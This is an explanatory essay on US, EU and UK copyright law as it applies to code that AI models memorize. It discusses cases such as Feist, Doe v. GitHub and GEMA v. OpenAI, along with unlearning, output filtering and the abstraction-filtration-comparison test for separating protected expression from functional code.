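# Which parts of memorized code a model must forget under copyright law

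## Copyright in code, memorization and unlearning: the basics

Code models are language models that write computer programs. Developers train them on very large collections of existing code, and they sometimes reproduce parts of it closely enough for the original programmer to recognize the work. Researchers call this memorization. A developer can respond by altering the model so that it no longer produces the code, which researchers call unlearning, or by blocking output that matches known code. Copyright may give the programmer limited grounds to ask for such a remedy. It covers the original choices in a program's text and structure, known as protected expression. It does not cover functionally dictated code, whose form follows from the task, from efficiency or compatibility, or from common practice. Most source files contain both, so when a model memorizes a whole file, the owner can usually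 object to only part of it.

Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University, made one of the best-known complaints about such copying when he wrote on Twitter that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, "emits large chunks of my copyrighted code". According to the developer news site DevClass, Davis had typed a comment asking for a sparse matrix transpose into a C++ file, and Copilot's top suggestion closely matched code he had written earlier, including the comments. Alex Graveley, the engineer who invented Copilot, replied that the two pieces of code were "Similar, but different."

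Both men may have been right. A sparse matrix is a table of numbers in which nearly every entry is zero, so programs store only the nonzero entries. Transposing it swaps rows and columns. The textbook way to do this is to count the entries that will belong to each new row, add up the counts to find where each row begins, and then put each entry in its place. That sequence is a method, which copyright does not protect, however well Davis carried it out. Copyright probably doesn't protect a counting loop that any C programmer would write, either. It is more likely to protect the wording of his comments, and perhaps his variable names and the way he divided up the work, if he had a real choice about them.

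Davis also complained that the suggestion came without its license, the LGPL (Lesser General Public License), which allows reuse on conditions. Those conditions apply only to what copyright protects. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), explains that nobody has the right to attach license terms to software that has no copyright.

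Other programmers with a similar grievance sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, their complaint included examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of their code (*Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, 2026). But the claims that survived to the appeal concerned missing attribution and breach of contract, not infringement, so the judges had no reason to decide which lines of the copied code were protected.

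### What copyright covers in a program

The US Copyright Act treats a program as a literary work, like a novel or a catalog, but it also defines a program as a set of instructions for bringing about a certain result in a computer. Much of the difficulty in software copyright comes from programs fitting both descriptions.

Section 102(a) of the Copyright Act (Title 17 of the United States Code) protects original works of authorship once they are fixed in a tangible medium. Section 102(b) withholds protection from any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gives it. In 1976, the House committee that reported the bill responded to fears that copyright in a program would extend to the programmer's methods. It explained that copyright covers the programmer's expression but not the processes the program carries out.

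The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright*, a model instruction that trial judges can read to juries, states the rule in everyday language and gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example of what no one can own. The example comes from *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on originality. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers, and Feist, a rival publisher, copied 1,309 listings from it. Four of them were fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copyists, which proved the copying. The directory as a whole had a valid copyright because it contained a foreword and original advertisements.

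Rural still lost. The Court held that originality requires independent creation and at least a minimal degree of creativity. The threshold is very low, and the great majority of works pass it, "no matter how crude, humble or obvious" the creative spark. But each component must meet it, so a work can be copyrighted while many of its parts are unprotected. Rural's alphabetical list of names, towns and numbers had no protection because the arrangement was "practically inevitable". Rural's labor did not change the result, because the Court rejected an older line of cases that had rewarded the "sweat of the brow".

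The case closely parallels memorized code. Feist copied material verbatim from a copyrighted source, and the copying was proven, but Feist did not infringe. A programmer who spends a month making a routine fast gains no copyright in its speed. A file can easily pass the originality test and still consist largely of lines that anyone may copy.

### What an owner has to prove

Under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction *17.5 Copyright Infringement*, an owner who sues must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original expression from the work. The owner must prove each by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

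Ownership is usually the easy element to establish, though AI has complicated it. The FSFE guide reports that in the United States, and probably across most of the European Union, code that a model wrote entirely by itself has no human author and so no copyright. If another model memorizes such code from its training data, there is no copyright owner who could object.

In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit separated the element of copying into two components. The first is copying in fact, meaning that one work actually derives from the other. The second is unlawful appropriation, meaning that the defendant took enough protected expression. Lawyers call this second component substantial similarity, but courts have also used that phrase for the first. This causes much confusion, because unprotected material, such as Rural's fictitious listings, can be excellent evidence of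 copying in fact but doesn't count toward unlawful appropriation.

Direct evidence of copying is rare, so the law accepts circumstantial proof. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying*, a plaintiff can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Without proof of access, the plaintiff can instead show similarity so striking that coincidence or a common source cannot explain it. Either showing raises a presumption of copying. Access is often easy to prove for a code model. According to the complaint in *Doe*, the developers trained Copilot on "all available public GitHub repositories".

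The defendant can then rebut the presumption by proving independent creation, which is a complete defense. The instruction's commentary cites a 1971 case in which an appeals court let stand a finding that the defendants had designed their jeweled pin themselves, even though they had seen the plaintiff's pin and theirs plainly resembled it. Under *Feist*, if two poets write identical poems without knowing of each other, both poems are original and copyrightable.

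If a model trained on the plaintiff's file, its developer cannot argue that the model never saw it. The developer can argue only that the model would have produced the same output anyway, from the other code in its training data. Testing that argument requires comparing the model with a similar one that never trained on the file. Memorization that shows up in this comparison is called counterfactual memorization.

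An owner who proves copying in fact must still prove substantial similarity. In software cases, courts first remove the unprotected elements, a step they call filtration, and compare only what is left. A defense such as fair use may still excuse the copying.

### How a model comes to reproduce code

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training on real text, the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that came next in that text more probable.

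Training usually teaches the model general patterns, such as how C programmers write loops, but sometimes it makes one particular passage highly probable from beginning to end. The probability of producing an exact copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose a system generates a 100-token function by drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If each correct token has a probability of 0.9, the system reproduces the whole function about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it does so more than once in three attempts.

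Repetition in the training data pushes those probabilities up. Training minimizes the total error over all the text, so a function that occurs in a thousand repositories counts a thousand times, and predicting it exactly reduces the error more. When a user complained on the forum Hacker News, Ryan, a member of the Copilot product team, guessed that the code, or something very like it, might appear many times in public repositories. He also suggested that Copilot might have drawn on similar code open in the user's editor. In that case the match would come from the prompt, and no change to the model's memory would prevent it.

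Code still belongs to its owner even when many people have copied it without its license. But some code is duplicated because it is standard, and standard code is the least likely to be protected by copyright.

In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define memorization for lawyers. A model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. They distinguish this from extraction, where a user deliberately gets the model to produce the copy, and from regurgitation, where the model generates a copy whatever the user intended. They argue that memorization happens in training and that a regurgitated output is only a symptom of it.

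How closely a copy matches the original matters legally. Exact reproduction repeats the original token for token, while near-verbatim reproduction changes a few details. Cooper and Grimmelmann reprint a *New York Times* article beside the version that GPT-4 generated. The two match for paragraphs, except that GPT-4's version has "yellow cabs" instead of "signature yellow cabs" and omits one or two sentences. In code, the equivalent would be a renamed variable or a dropped comment.

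Functional reproduction means writing new code that does what the old code did, in different words. When a model does this with a function from its training data, it is called functional memorization. Section 102(b) leaves behavior free for anyone to imitate, so functional reproduction is often lawful, but rewording code does not guarantee that it is. LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, reported a dispute over version 7.0.0 of chardet, an LGPL library that a developer had rewritten with AI tools and released under the more permissive MIT license. He called the result an independent work. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the model had read the LGPL source at one stage, and LWN noted that a rewrite in a new style can get past similarity checkers but may still legally depend on the old code.

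The cleaner method is to keep the original code out of the process. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes a developer who reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to rebuild seven of Adobe's creative programs. According to the project, the work relied only on public specifications and on observing how the originals behave. It is unclear how accurate that description is.

### Unlearning and filtering

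Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces, or no longer reflects, chosen data, called the forget set. Forget quality measures how thoroughly the method removes that data, and model utility measures how well the model still does everything else. Improving one tends to reduce the other. If the forget set is Davis's whole file, the method will make the model less likely to produce his comments, but also less likely to produce the ordinary loops and declarations it needs to write other C programs.

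An output filter checks text as the model generates it and blocks or flags anything that matches known code, without changing the model. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of that work. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it is, in the sense copyright law uses, in which case a filter leaves the copy inside the model untouched. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, reply that a successful extraction does not by itself establish that the model holds a copy, and they would assess the risk by looking at outputs. They also argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement.

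### Why code is a hard case

That argument is especially strong for software. A writer can rearrange a sentence in dozens of ways and still be understood, but code must follow strict syntax. The compiler, the software that translates code for the machine, rejects a misplaced bracket. Code must also call other programs by their exact names. Within those limits, programmers follow shared idioms, partly because they learned from the same examples and partly because colleagues expect it, so two people who have never met will write nearly the same loop to add up a list.

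Identical text is therefore weaker evidence of copying in code than in prose, and a weaker sign that anyone took something protected. Haviv and colleagues argue more generally that memorization often involves generic or functional material, so tests that count such material overstate the risk of infringement. Stronger evidence comes from matches that the code's function does not explain, such as an odd turn of phrase in a comment or a mistake that appears in both versions. The comments in Copilot's suggestion are the most useful part of Davis's complaint because they help to show where the code came from and are among the parts he is most likely to own.

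A developer who receives such a complaint first has to determine whether any law obliges it to act on the model. US law supplies most of the answers, but European Union, German and UK law differ in places. If there may be a duty, the developer separates the protected parts of the file from the rest, looks for evidence that the output derived from that file, and measures how much of the file's protected expression it contains. Following this order can save work, because under the Ninth Circuit's instructions a claim fails if either access or substantial similarity is missing, so the developer need not examine the other. Only code that survives these steps belongs in a forget set on copyright grounds. After unlearning, the developer has to check that the code is gone and that the model still works, and decide what an output filter should catch.

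## Whether the law requires a model to forget code

Copyright gives programmers no general right to make a model forget their code. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and that right motivated much unlearning research. A copyright owner, however, has to sue, prove infringement and persuade a judge that a particular remedy fits. The judge may award money or restrict the model's outputs without requiring any change to the model. No court in any country is known to have ordered a developer to make a model unlearn code.

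A complaint like Tim Davis's creates no duty by itself, but it can make later infringement more expensive. US courts can award statutory damages of up to $30,000 per work without proof of loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement is willful. A developer that continues after a specific warning looks more willful than one that never knew. But the owner of a US work must register the copyright before suing, and generally cannot collect statutory damages for infringement that began before registration. Programmers who post code on GitHub often never register it.

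### What a court can order

Infringing copies of a programmer's file could exist in the repositories that the developer downloaded and stored as training files, in the model's weights, or in the text that the model outputs to users. The weights are the model's trained parameters, which may encode the file well enough to reproduce it.

Section 502 of the Copyright Act lets a court issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, on reasonable terms to prevent infringement. Section 503 lets a court impound copies during the case and order their destruction after judgment. Both powers also cover plates, molds, master tapes and other articles used to reproduce the copies. Section 504 covers damages, which compensate for past infringement at any of the three points but don't change the model.

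| Where the copy is | Orders that can reach it | Does the model have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training files | Impoundment, destruction, an injunction against using them again | No. Deleting the files leaves the trained weights as they were |
| Weights | An injunction, or destruction if the court treats the weights as an infringing copy or as an article for making copies | Yes, through unlearning, retraining or withdrawal |
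| Outputs | An injunction against generating or distributing the code | Not necessarily. An output filter may be enough |

Winning a copyright case doesn't guarantee an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court required the owner to show that money cannot repair the injury and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an order. A programmer who wants a few comments and a distinctive data layout removed from a model with millions of users may struggle to show that the hardships favor removal, especially if a filter would keep that material out of the model's output. Federal rules also require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. A judge who ordered unlearning would have to identify the code, and an order covering a whole file could force the model's developer to remove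 lines that anyone may copy.

Most existing agreements and orders do not require a company to change its model. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics. Two months later the judge refused a preliminary injunction against training on the lyrics. When Anthropic settled *Bartz*, a class action by book authors, it agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but not to alter its models. The Federal Trade Commission has gone further, but under consumer protection law rather than copyright. Its 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete entire facial recognition models that it had built with users' photos.

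An order has less practical effect when a model's weights have been published. A court can stop the developer from distributing the model, but thousands of people may already have downloaded it, and the order generally would not bind them.

### Whether the weights are a copy

The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. A DVD is therefore a copy of a film even though people need a player to watch it. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the same reasoning to argue that a model can itself be a copy of a work if someone can get the work back out, however the model's parameters encode it.

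A German court accepted a similar argument in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the models held them only as probability values. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics, and the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. It held that the European exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyze them, did not cover memorization. The court also held that the outputs infringed and that OpenAI was responsible for them, because it had chosen the training data and the users had only typed simple prompts.

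The injunction the court granted GEMA is the closest any ruling has come to ordering a model to forget. The judges treated memorization as a separate infringement, so filtering the outputs probably would not satisfy them. The judgment was open to appeal when issued, and it concerned lyrics, which contain far more free choice than most code. For programs, the German Copyright Act lets an owner demand the destruction of unlawfully made copies unless that would be disproportionate. An owner of memorized code could argue that the weights are such a copy, but a court would probably hesitate to order the destruction of a whole model if unlearning could remove the code.

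A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, complained that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs. Its remaining claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store Getty's works and never had. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

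The two decisions rest on different facts as well as different statutes. The Munich judges had evidence that the models returned the works at issue, while Smith decided her case on the basis that the weights contained no copies. Her reasoning would not clearly protect a model that returned a programmer's file line by line.

In the United States, the best official guidance is the Copyright Office's report on AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. The Office concluded that a model's weights may infringe if the model has retained substantial protectable expression from a work. If its outputs closely resemble the training data, there is a strong argument that the weights are infringing copies. The report does not bind judges, but its test suits code well. A model that has memorized a standard sorting routine may have retained plenty of text but no protectable expression, in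 which case its weights would not infringe because of that routine.

Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, objects to this view in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production* (2024). He argues that copyright concerns people's access to expression and does not cover every physical process that is technically copying. His main target is copying during training, but the argument extends to weights, because people get no expression from them until the model generates text. Haviv and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion when they assess infringement from outputs.

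US judges have said little that settles the question. In 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, called it nonsensical to treat a language model as an infringing adaptation of the books it was trained on. In 2024 another California judge let artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contained copies of their work. Both judges were deciding whether the complaints could go forward, before anyone had tested the models in court.

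Section 503 may also give owners a way around the argument. If an infringing output is a copy, a model that produces it might be an article for reproducing copies, like a printing plate, even if the weights are not a copy. But unlike a plate, which prints one book, a code model can also write many programs that infringe nothing. A judge who accepted the comparison would therefore still have good reason to choose a narrower order.

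### Where fair use stands

Even if the weights hold a copy, making it may have been a fair use, in which case the developer has not infringed. US courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Copying code is somewhat easier to defend than copying fiction because code is functional. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface was a fair use.

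Two California judges ruled on the training of language models in June 2025. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. He ruled for Anthropic on training even though he assumed that its models had retained compressed copies of the books. One reason was that the authors suing Anthropic did not allege that any infringing text had reached users, because Anthropic filtered the model's output. If other courts follow him, a developer with a working filter may not have to remove memorized text from the model.

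Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria also found fair use, but mainly because the authors offered too little evidence of market harm. He warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many cases. Meta's expert could not get its models to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, so the judge had little memorization to consider. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the 13 authors asked him for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already reached different answers.

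In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of the case summaries in Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a competing search tool on them. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test how far the reasoning goes. ROSS's tool found existing court opinions for its users, whereas a code model can write new programs. ROSS's tool also competed directly with Westlaw. Whether a code model competes with its training data depends on the code. Copilot probably doesn't compete with a sparse matrix library in general, but a suggestion that replaces one of the library's functions might.

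The law may treat training and outputs differently. In *Concord*, the publishers asked the court to hold that Anthropic infringed 499 lyrics, both by copying them for training and by reproducing them in Claude's output. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), an entry in a log of AI copyright cases, Anthropic argues that the court must judge training separately from outputs, and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear. The Munich court rejected a similar argument about users. The court in *Concord* was due to hear both sides' motions on 21 October 2026.

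European and UK law have no general fair use defense. The EU's exception for text and data mining applies to software as well as prose, but owners can opt out, and the Munich court interpreted it as not covering memorization. The UK exception is narrower and covers only non-commercial research.

### What *Doe v. GitHub* decided

The most important appellate decision about a code model settled much less than the reaction to it suggested. It came in a suit that five anonymous programmers filed against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022. They alleged breaches of licenses and contracts, along with various other wrongs, but according to *The Copilot Litigation*, a case summary by the law firm BakerHostetler, they never claimed copyright infringement.

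An early order in the case let the contract claims and two claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) continue, but dismissed others, including fraud, unjust enrichment, unfair competition and negligence, with permission to amend them (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). By the time of the appeal, one DMCA claim and two contract claims remained.

The DMCA claim concerned copyright management information, such as author names, copyright notices and license terms. Section 1202(b) makes it unlawful to intentionally remove or alter that information, or to distribute works knowing that someone has done so without authority, if the person knows or has reason to know that this will help infringement. The claim was attractive to the programmers because statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a tool used millions of times could lead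 to enormous damages. The DMCA also lets a court order the "remedial modification" of a product involved in a violation, which is closer to unlearning than anything in section 503.

The district court dismissed the claim because Copilot's snippets were not identical to the programmers' code, according to law professor Contreras (2026). It then allowed an appeal before the rest of the case was over, which the law firm Venable described as one of the first such appeals to involve AI (*DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The question on appeal was whether section 1202(b) has an "identicality" requirement, meaning that someone can be liable for removing information from a copy only if the copy is exact (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Doe 1 v. Github*).

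The Ninth Circuit first held that the programmers had standing, the right to bring the claim in federal court, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution. A programmer who wants a court order about future conduct may therefore be able to get into court by showing that a model can reproduce a file, without proving that a stranger has already received it.

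The plaintiffs lost on the substance. Judge Eric Miller, writing for the panel on 16 September 2026, reasoned that Copilot generates new text that never had the author's name, rather than stripping the name from a copy of an existing program. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes his statement that someone who makes a new work without the information "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything". (The headline is wrong to call this a district court decision.) Tearing the title page out of a book of poems removes the poet's name, but writing out one of the poems from memory without the name does not, although it may well infringe copyright.

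The court could call the outputs new works, even though the complaint contained examples that were "essentially verbatim", because Miller was asking whether anyone had removed information from a copy, not whether the output was original or took protected expression. The panel did not decide whether any Copilot output infringes copyright, because nobody had brought that claim. Miller declined to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims", which implies that a programmer with such a complaint should sue for infringement.

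A few months earlier, Larissa Bersh had read the provision more broadly in *Beyond Infringement* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2026), as requiring that copyright information accompany a work whenever someone copies it. On that reading, an unattributed verbatim output would be a violation. The statute's wording favors the panel, since "remove" normally means taking away something that was there. Bersh's reading fits the purpose better, because a user who receives unattributed code is equally uninformed whether the information was removed or never included.

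The court left some room for future claims. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, quotes the rule that a plaintiff must allege removal or alteration "from copies of existing protected works". It adds that similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. So if a tool retrieved a file from a repository, deleted the license header and pasted the rest into a user's editor, the programmer who wrote the file could still have a claim.

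Another possible claim concerns training. Developers often clean their data, and if GitHub or OpenAI deleted license headers while preparing the code, that would look much more like removal. The programmers raised this "input" theory too late. Miller wrote that their complaint "is not about training", and the panel treated the theory as forfeited and did not rule on its merits. Another plaintiff could plead it properly, but would then face a fair use defense. In *Kadrey*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a claim that Meta had removed copyright information from books before training. Section 1202(b)(1) applies only if the removal helps an infringement, and Meta's copying was not an infringement because it was fair use. Under that reasoning, the input theory succeeds only if training infringes.

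Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, praised the court for refusing to stretch a narrow provision. He was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported the defendants. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, told Vaughan-Nichols that it was "very easy to overread this decision". Her view is the stronger one for memorized code, because the ruling removes one route to a court-ordered change in a model but leaves an ordinary infringement suit as available as before. The ruling may affect lyrics first, since Anthropic cited it in *Concord* the day after it came out, seeking to defeat the publishers' DMCA claim.

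The programmers had 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, unless the court gave them longer. It is unclear whether they asked. A petition to the Supreme Court would be due by 15 December 2026, unless a rehearing request or an extension has moved the date. The two contract claims remain with the district court.

### What an open-source license requires

Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, pointed out to Vaughan-Nichols that it is still an open question whether the defendants honored the programmers' licenses. Nearly all such licenses require anyone who copies the code to keep the copyright notice and the author's name, and breaking that requirement can be more than a breach of contract.

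The leading case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen had released model-train software free of charge under the Artistic License, which required anyone who modified and distributed the code to keep his notices and describe their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. The trial court thought Jacobsen had at most a contract claim, but the Federal Circuit disagreed on appeal. It held that because the license gave permission to copy "provided that" the user met its terms, those terms were conditions on the permission, and copying without meeting them was infringement.

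In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a license term is copyright infringement only if two conditions are met. The term must limit the scope of the license, and the breach must involve an act that the copyright owner has the exclusive right to control, such as copying or distributing. Breaking the notice requirement in an open-source license will usually meet both conditions when someone copies protected code.

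The problem with memorized code may therefore be that the output omits something the license requires. The MIT license, for example, allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice and license text stay with the code. If a model reproduces an MIT-licensed file and the system supplies both, perhaps by using a tool that finds the source of a match, the user can comply with the license without the model having to forget the code. Deletion would also be a strange remedy for an author who published the code so that other people could use it.

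Attribution doesn't solve every case. Under the GPL (General Public License), anyone who distributes a program containing the code must also offer the whole program under the GPL with its source. The user can learn of this obligation from an attribution notice, but a company building a closed product cannot meet it and would need the code blocked or rewritten. Davis's license, the LGPL, is less demanding because it lets closed programs link to the library under certain conditions. Some licenses also allow time to fix a violation. Under version 3 of the GPL, for example, first-time violators fully regain permission if they fix the problem within 30 days of a notice from the copyright holder.

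A court may decline to issue an order even when the breach is clear. After Jacobsen won his appeal, the trial court refused him a preliminary injunction because he had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. The parties settled in 2010. A copyright holder also can't enforce license conditions under copyright law if the copying is fair use or if copyright doesn't protect the code.

### Claims that cover what code does

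Trade secret law is the main reason a developer can't always ignore functionally dictated code. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects methods, processes and code if they are valuable because they are secret and the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company's private pricing algorithm can qualify even if there is only one sensible way to write it. Rewording the code is not a defense, so functional memorization can be a problem under trade secret law even though copyright often permits it.

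Code that its owner put in a public repository is no longer secret, so most trade secret claims over public training data fail at the outset. The legal risk comes from leaked code, or from private code that customers paste into a chat and the developer later uses for training. The developer is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained or disclosed the secret improperly, and a warning from the owner can give it that knowledge. Courts can then order "affirmative actions" to protect the secret, which could plausibly include unlearning. The forget set would have to cover the method as well as the text of the code. If the owner discovers the leak late, the model may already have revealed the method to enough people to end its secrecy.

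Patents also protect function, and someone who invents a patented method independently still infringes by using it. But a patent is a published document, and a model does not normally infringe by containing a description of the method or writing code for it, because infringing a patented method requires carrying out its steps, usually by running the program. A developer might be liable for encouraging its users to do that, if it knew about the patent and knew that their use would infringe. A patent owner therefore has more reason to pursue the companies that run the code than to ask for its removal from a model. Many software patents have also been hard to defend since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), in which the Supreme Court barred patents on abstract ideas that merely run on an ordinary computer.

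## How courts separate expression from function

Copyright lets anyone imitate what a program does, so a programmer who relies on it must identify something else in the code that it protects. US courts usually look for this protected expression with the abstraction-filtration-comparison test. A court breaks the owner's program into levels, from its overall purpose down to its individual instructions, removes whatever copyright does not protect at each level, and compares what is left with the other program. The test became established in 1992, when it replaced a rule that protected too much.

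### The rule it replaced

The broad rule came from the Third Circuit's decision in *Whelan Associates, Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory, Inc.* (1986). Elaine Whelan had written a program, Dentalab, which handled orders, stock, invoices and accounts for Jaslow Dental Laboratory. Rand Jaslow, an officer of the laboratory, later developed a program in another language that did the same work on smaller computers. Whelan's company did not allege that he had copied any lines of code, but its expert testified that the screens and most of the file structures were virtually identical, and that five important routines, including invoicing and the end-of-month procedure, worked in almost the same way.

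The Third Circuit held that a practical work's purpose is its idea, and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. It defined Dentalab's purpose as helping to run a dental laboratory. Competing programs did that with different structures, so Dentalab's structure was not necessary, and Jaslow had infringed by using a similar one. The judges noted that coding is a comparatively small part of a program's cost, and they wanted copyright to protect the more valuable design work.

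Under this rule, very little memorized code would be free to use. When a program's purpose is this broad, programmers can nearly always find another way to write it, so few of its details, even standard ones, are strictly necessary.

The *Whelan* rule lost most of its influence after the Second Circuit's decision in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992). The judges pointed out that a program consists of many subroutines, each with its own idea, so a court can't pick one idea for the whole program and treat the rest as expression. They also thought that *Feist*, the telephone directory case, had undermined *Whelan* by holding that effort alone doesn't entitle a work to copyright.

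Judge George Pratt had already rejected *Whelan* at trial, in the Eastern District of New York's *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc* (1991). He relied on Randall Davis, an MIT computer scientist he had appointed as the court's expert, who explained that a program is both a text and a behavior, and that its routines need not run in the order in which they appear in the text. *Whelan* had treated "structure", "sequence" and "organization" as synonyms, so it was unclear whether it protected text or behavior. Pratt suggested that the statute may exclude behavior from protection altogether, as a process or method of operation, and compared the programs as text. On that view, functional memorization infringes only if the new code also resembles the old code's text or the way the programmer organized it.

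The Second Circuit's replacement test also has critics. Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, objected that the opinion "fails to establish a coherent doctrine", and the judges admitted that the limits of protection for program structure were not completely clear. However, Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, describe the test as the main tool for software copyright cases. They report that the Tenth Circuit uses it for every kind of copyright case and the Sixth Circuit does so with a slight variation.

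### Abstraction

Abstraction means describing the same program in increasingly general terms. The idea comes from Judge Learned Hand, who observed in a 1930 case about a play that anyone can summarize a plot more and more generally until only its theme remains. At some point, the summary contains only ideas and none of the playwright's expression. For software, the Second Circuit told judges to start from the code and retrace the programmer's steps back to the program's ultimate function.

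The most widely used list of levels comes from the Tenth Circuit's *The Gates Rubber Company v. Bando Chemical Industries, Limited* (1993). Gates made industrial rubber belts and had a program, Design Flex, that helped its salespeople choose the right belt. Bando, a competitor, hired a Gates employee who then produced a similar program. The court named six levels, which the table applies to an imaginary payroll program.

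| Level | In a payroll program | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Calculating and paying wages | Always an unprotected idea |
| Structure | The division into timekeeping, tax and payment, and the way control and data pass between them | Varies from program to program |
| Modules | The tax module, which performs the operation "deduct tax" on a type of data, "employee" | The basic function is nearly always unprotected |
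| Algorithms and data structures | The steps for finding the right tax rate; the exact layout of an employee's record | The steps are often an unprotected process; the layout varies |
| Source code | The text that the programmer writes | Almost always protected, unless merger or scènes à faire applies |
| Object code | The zeros and ones that the computer runs | The same as source code |

These levels vary by program. Judge Pratt used five: object code, source code, parameter lists, the services the program required from the operating system, and a general outline. The Tenth Circuit expected judges to rely on expert witnesses to find the levels that suit a particular program.

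Abstraction prevents either side from choosing the only description of the code, but it does not determine what copyright protects. If a model reproduces a programmer's sorting function, the programmer will call it 30 lines of original text and the model's developer will call it a well-known method, and both will be right. Models usually reproduce source code, the level of abstraction at which the owner's position is strongest, so a model developer who wants to keep a memorized passage has to rely on filtration.

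### Filtration: efficiency and merger

Filtration goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a Supreme Court case about a book that taught a bookkeeping system and included ruled forms for using it. The Court held that anyone could copy the forms, because nobody could use the system without them or something similar. The Second Circuit reasoned that copyright likewise does not protect the parts of a program that are necessarily incidental to its function.

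Under the merger rule, expression loses protection when an idea can take only one form or a few. Efficiency often reduces the choices that far. This C code finds the position of a value in a sorted list:

```c
while (lo < hi) {
    mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
    if (a[mid] < key) lo = mid + 1;
    else hi = mid;
}
```

Searching a sorted list of a million entries from beginning to end may take a million comparisons, while binary search takes about 20. Under a literal reading of *Whelan*, binary search would be expression because the slower method also works. Under *Altai*, a court considers only the practical options. Once a programmer has decided to search efficiently, there are few sensible ways to write the loop, and they differ mainly in small details.

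The Second Circuit gave another reason for ignoring efficient code: programmers all want efficiency, so a shared design is weak evidence that anyone copied.

Copyright can still protect efficient code. If a programmer had a dozen equally fast ways to divide a task into routines, speed did not dictate the choice. A comment above a loop does not affect the loop's speed, so efficiency is no reason to call the comment functional.

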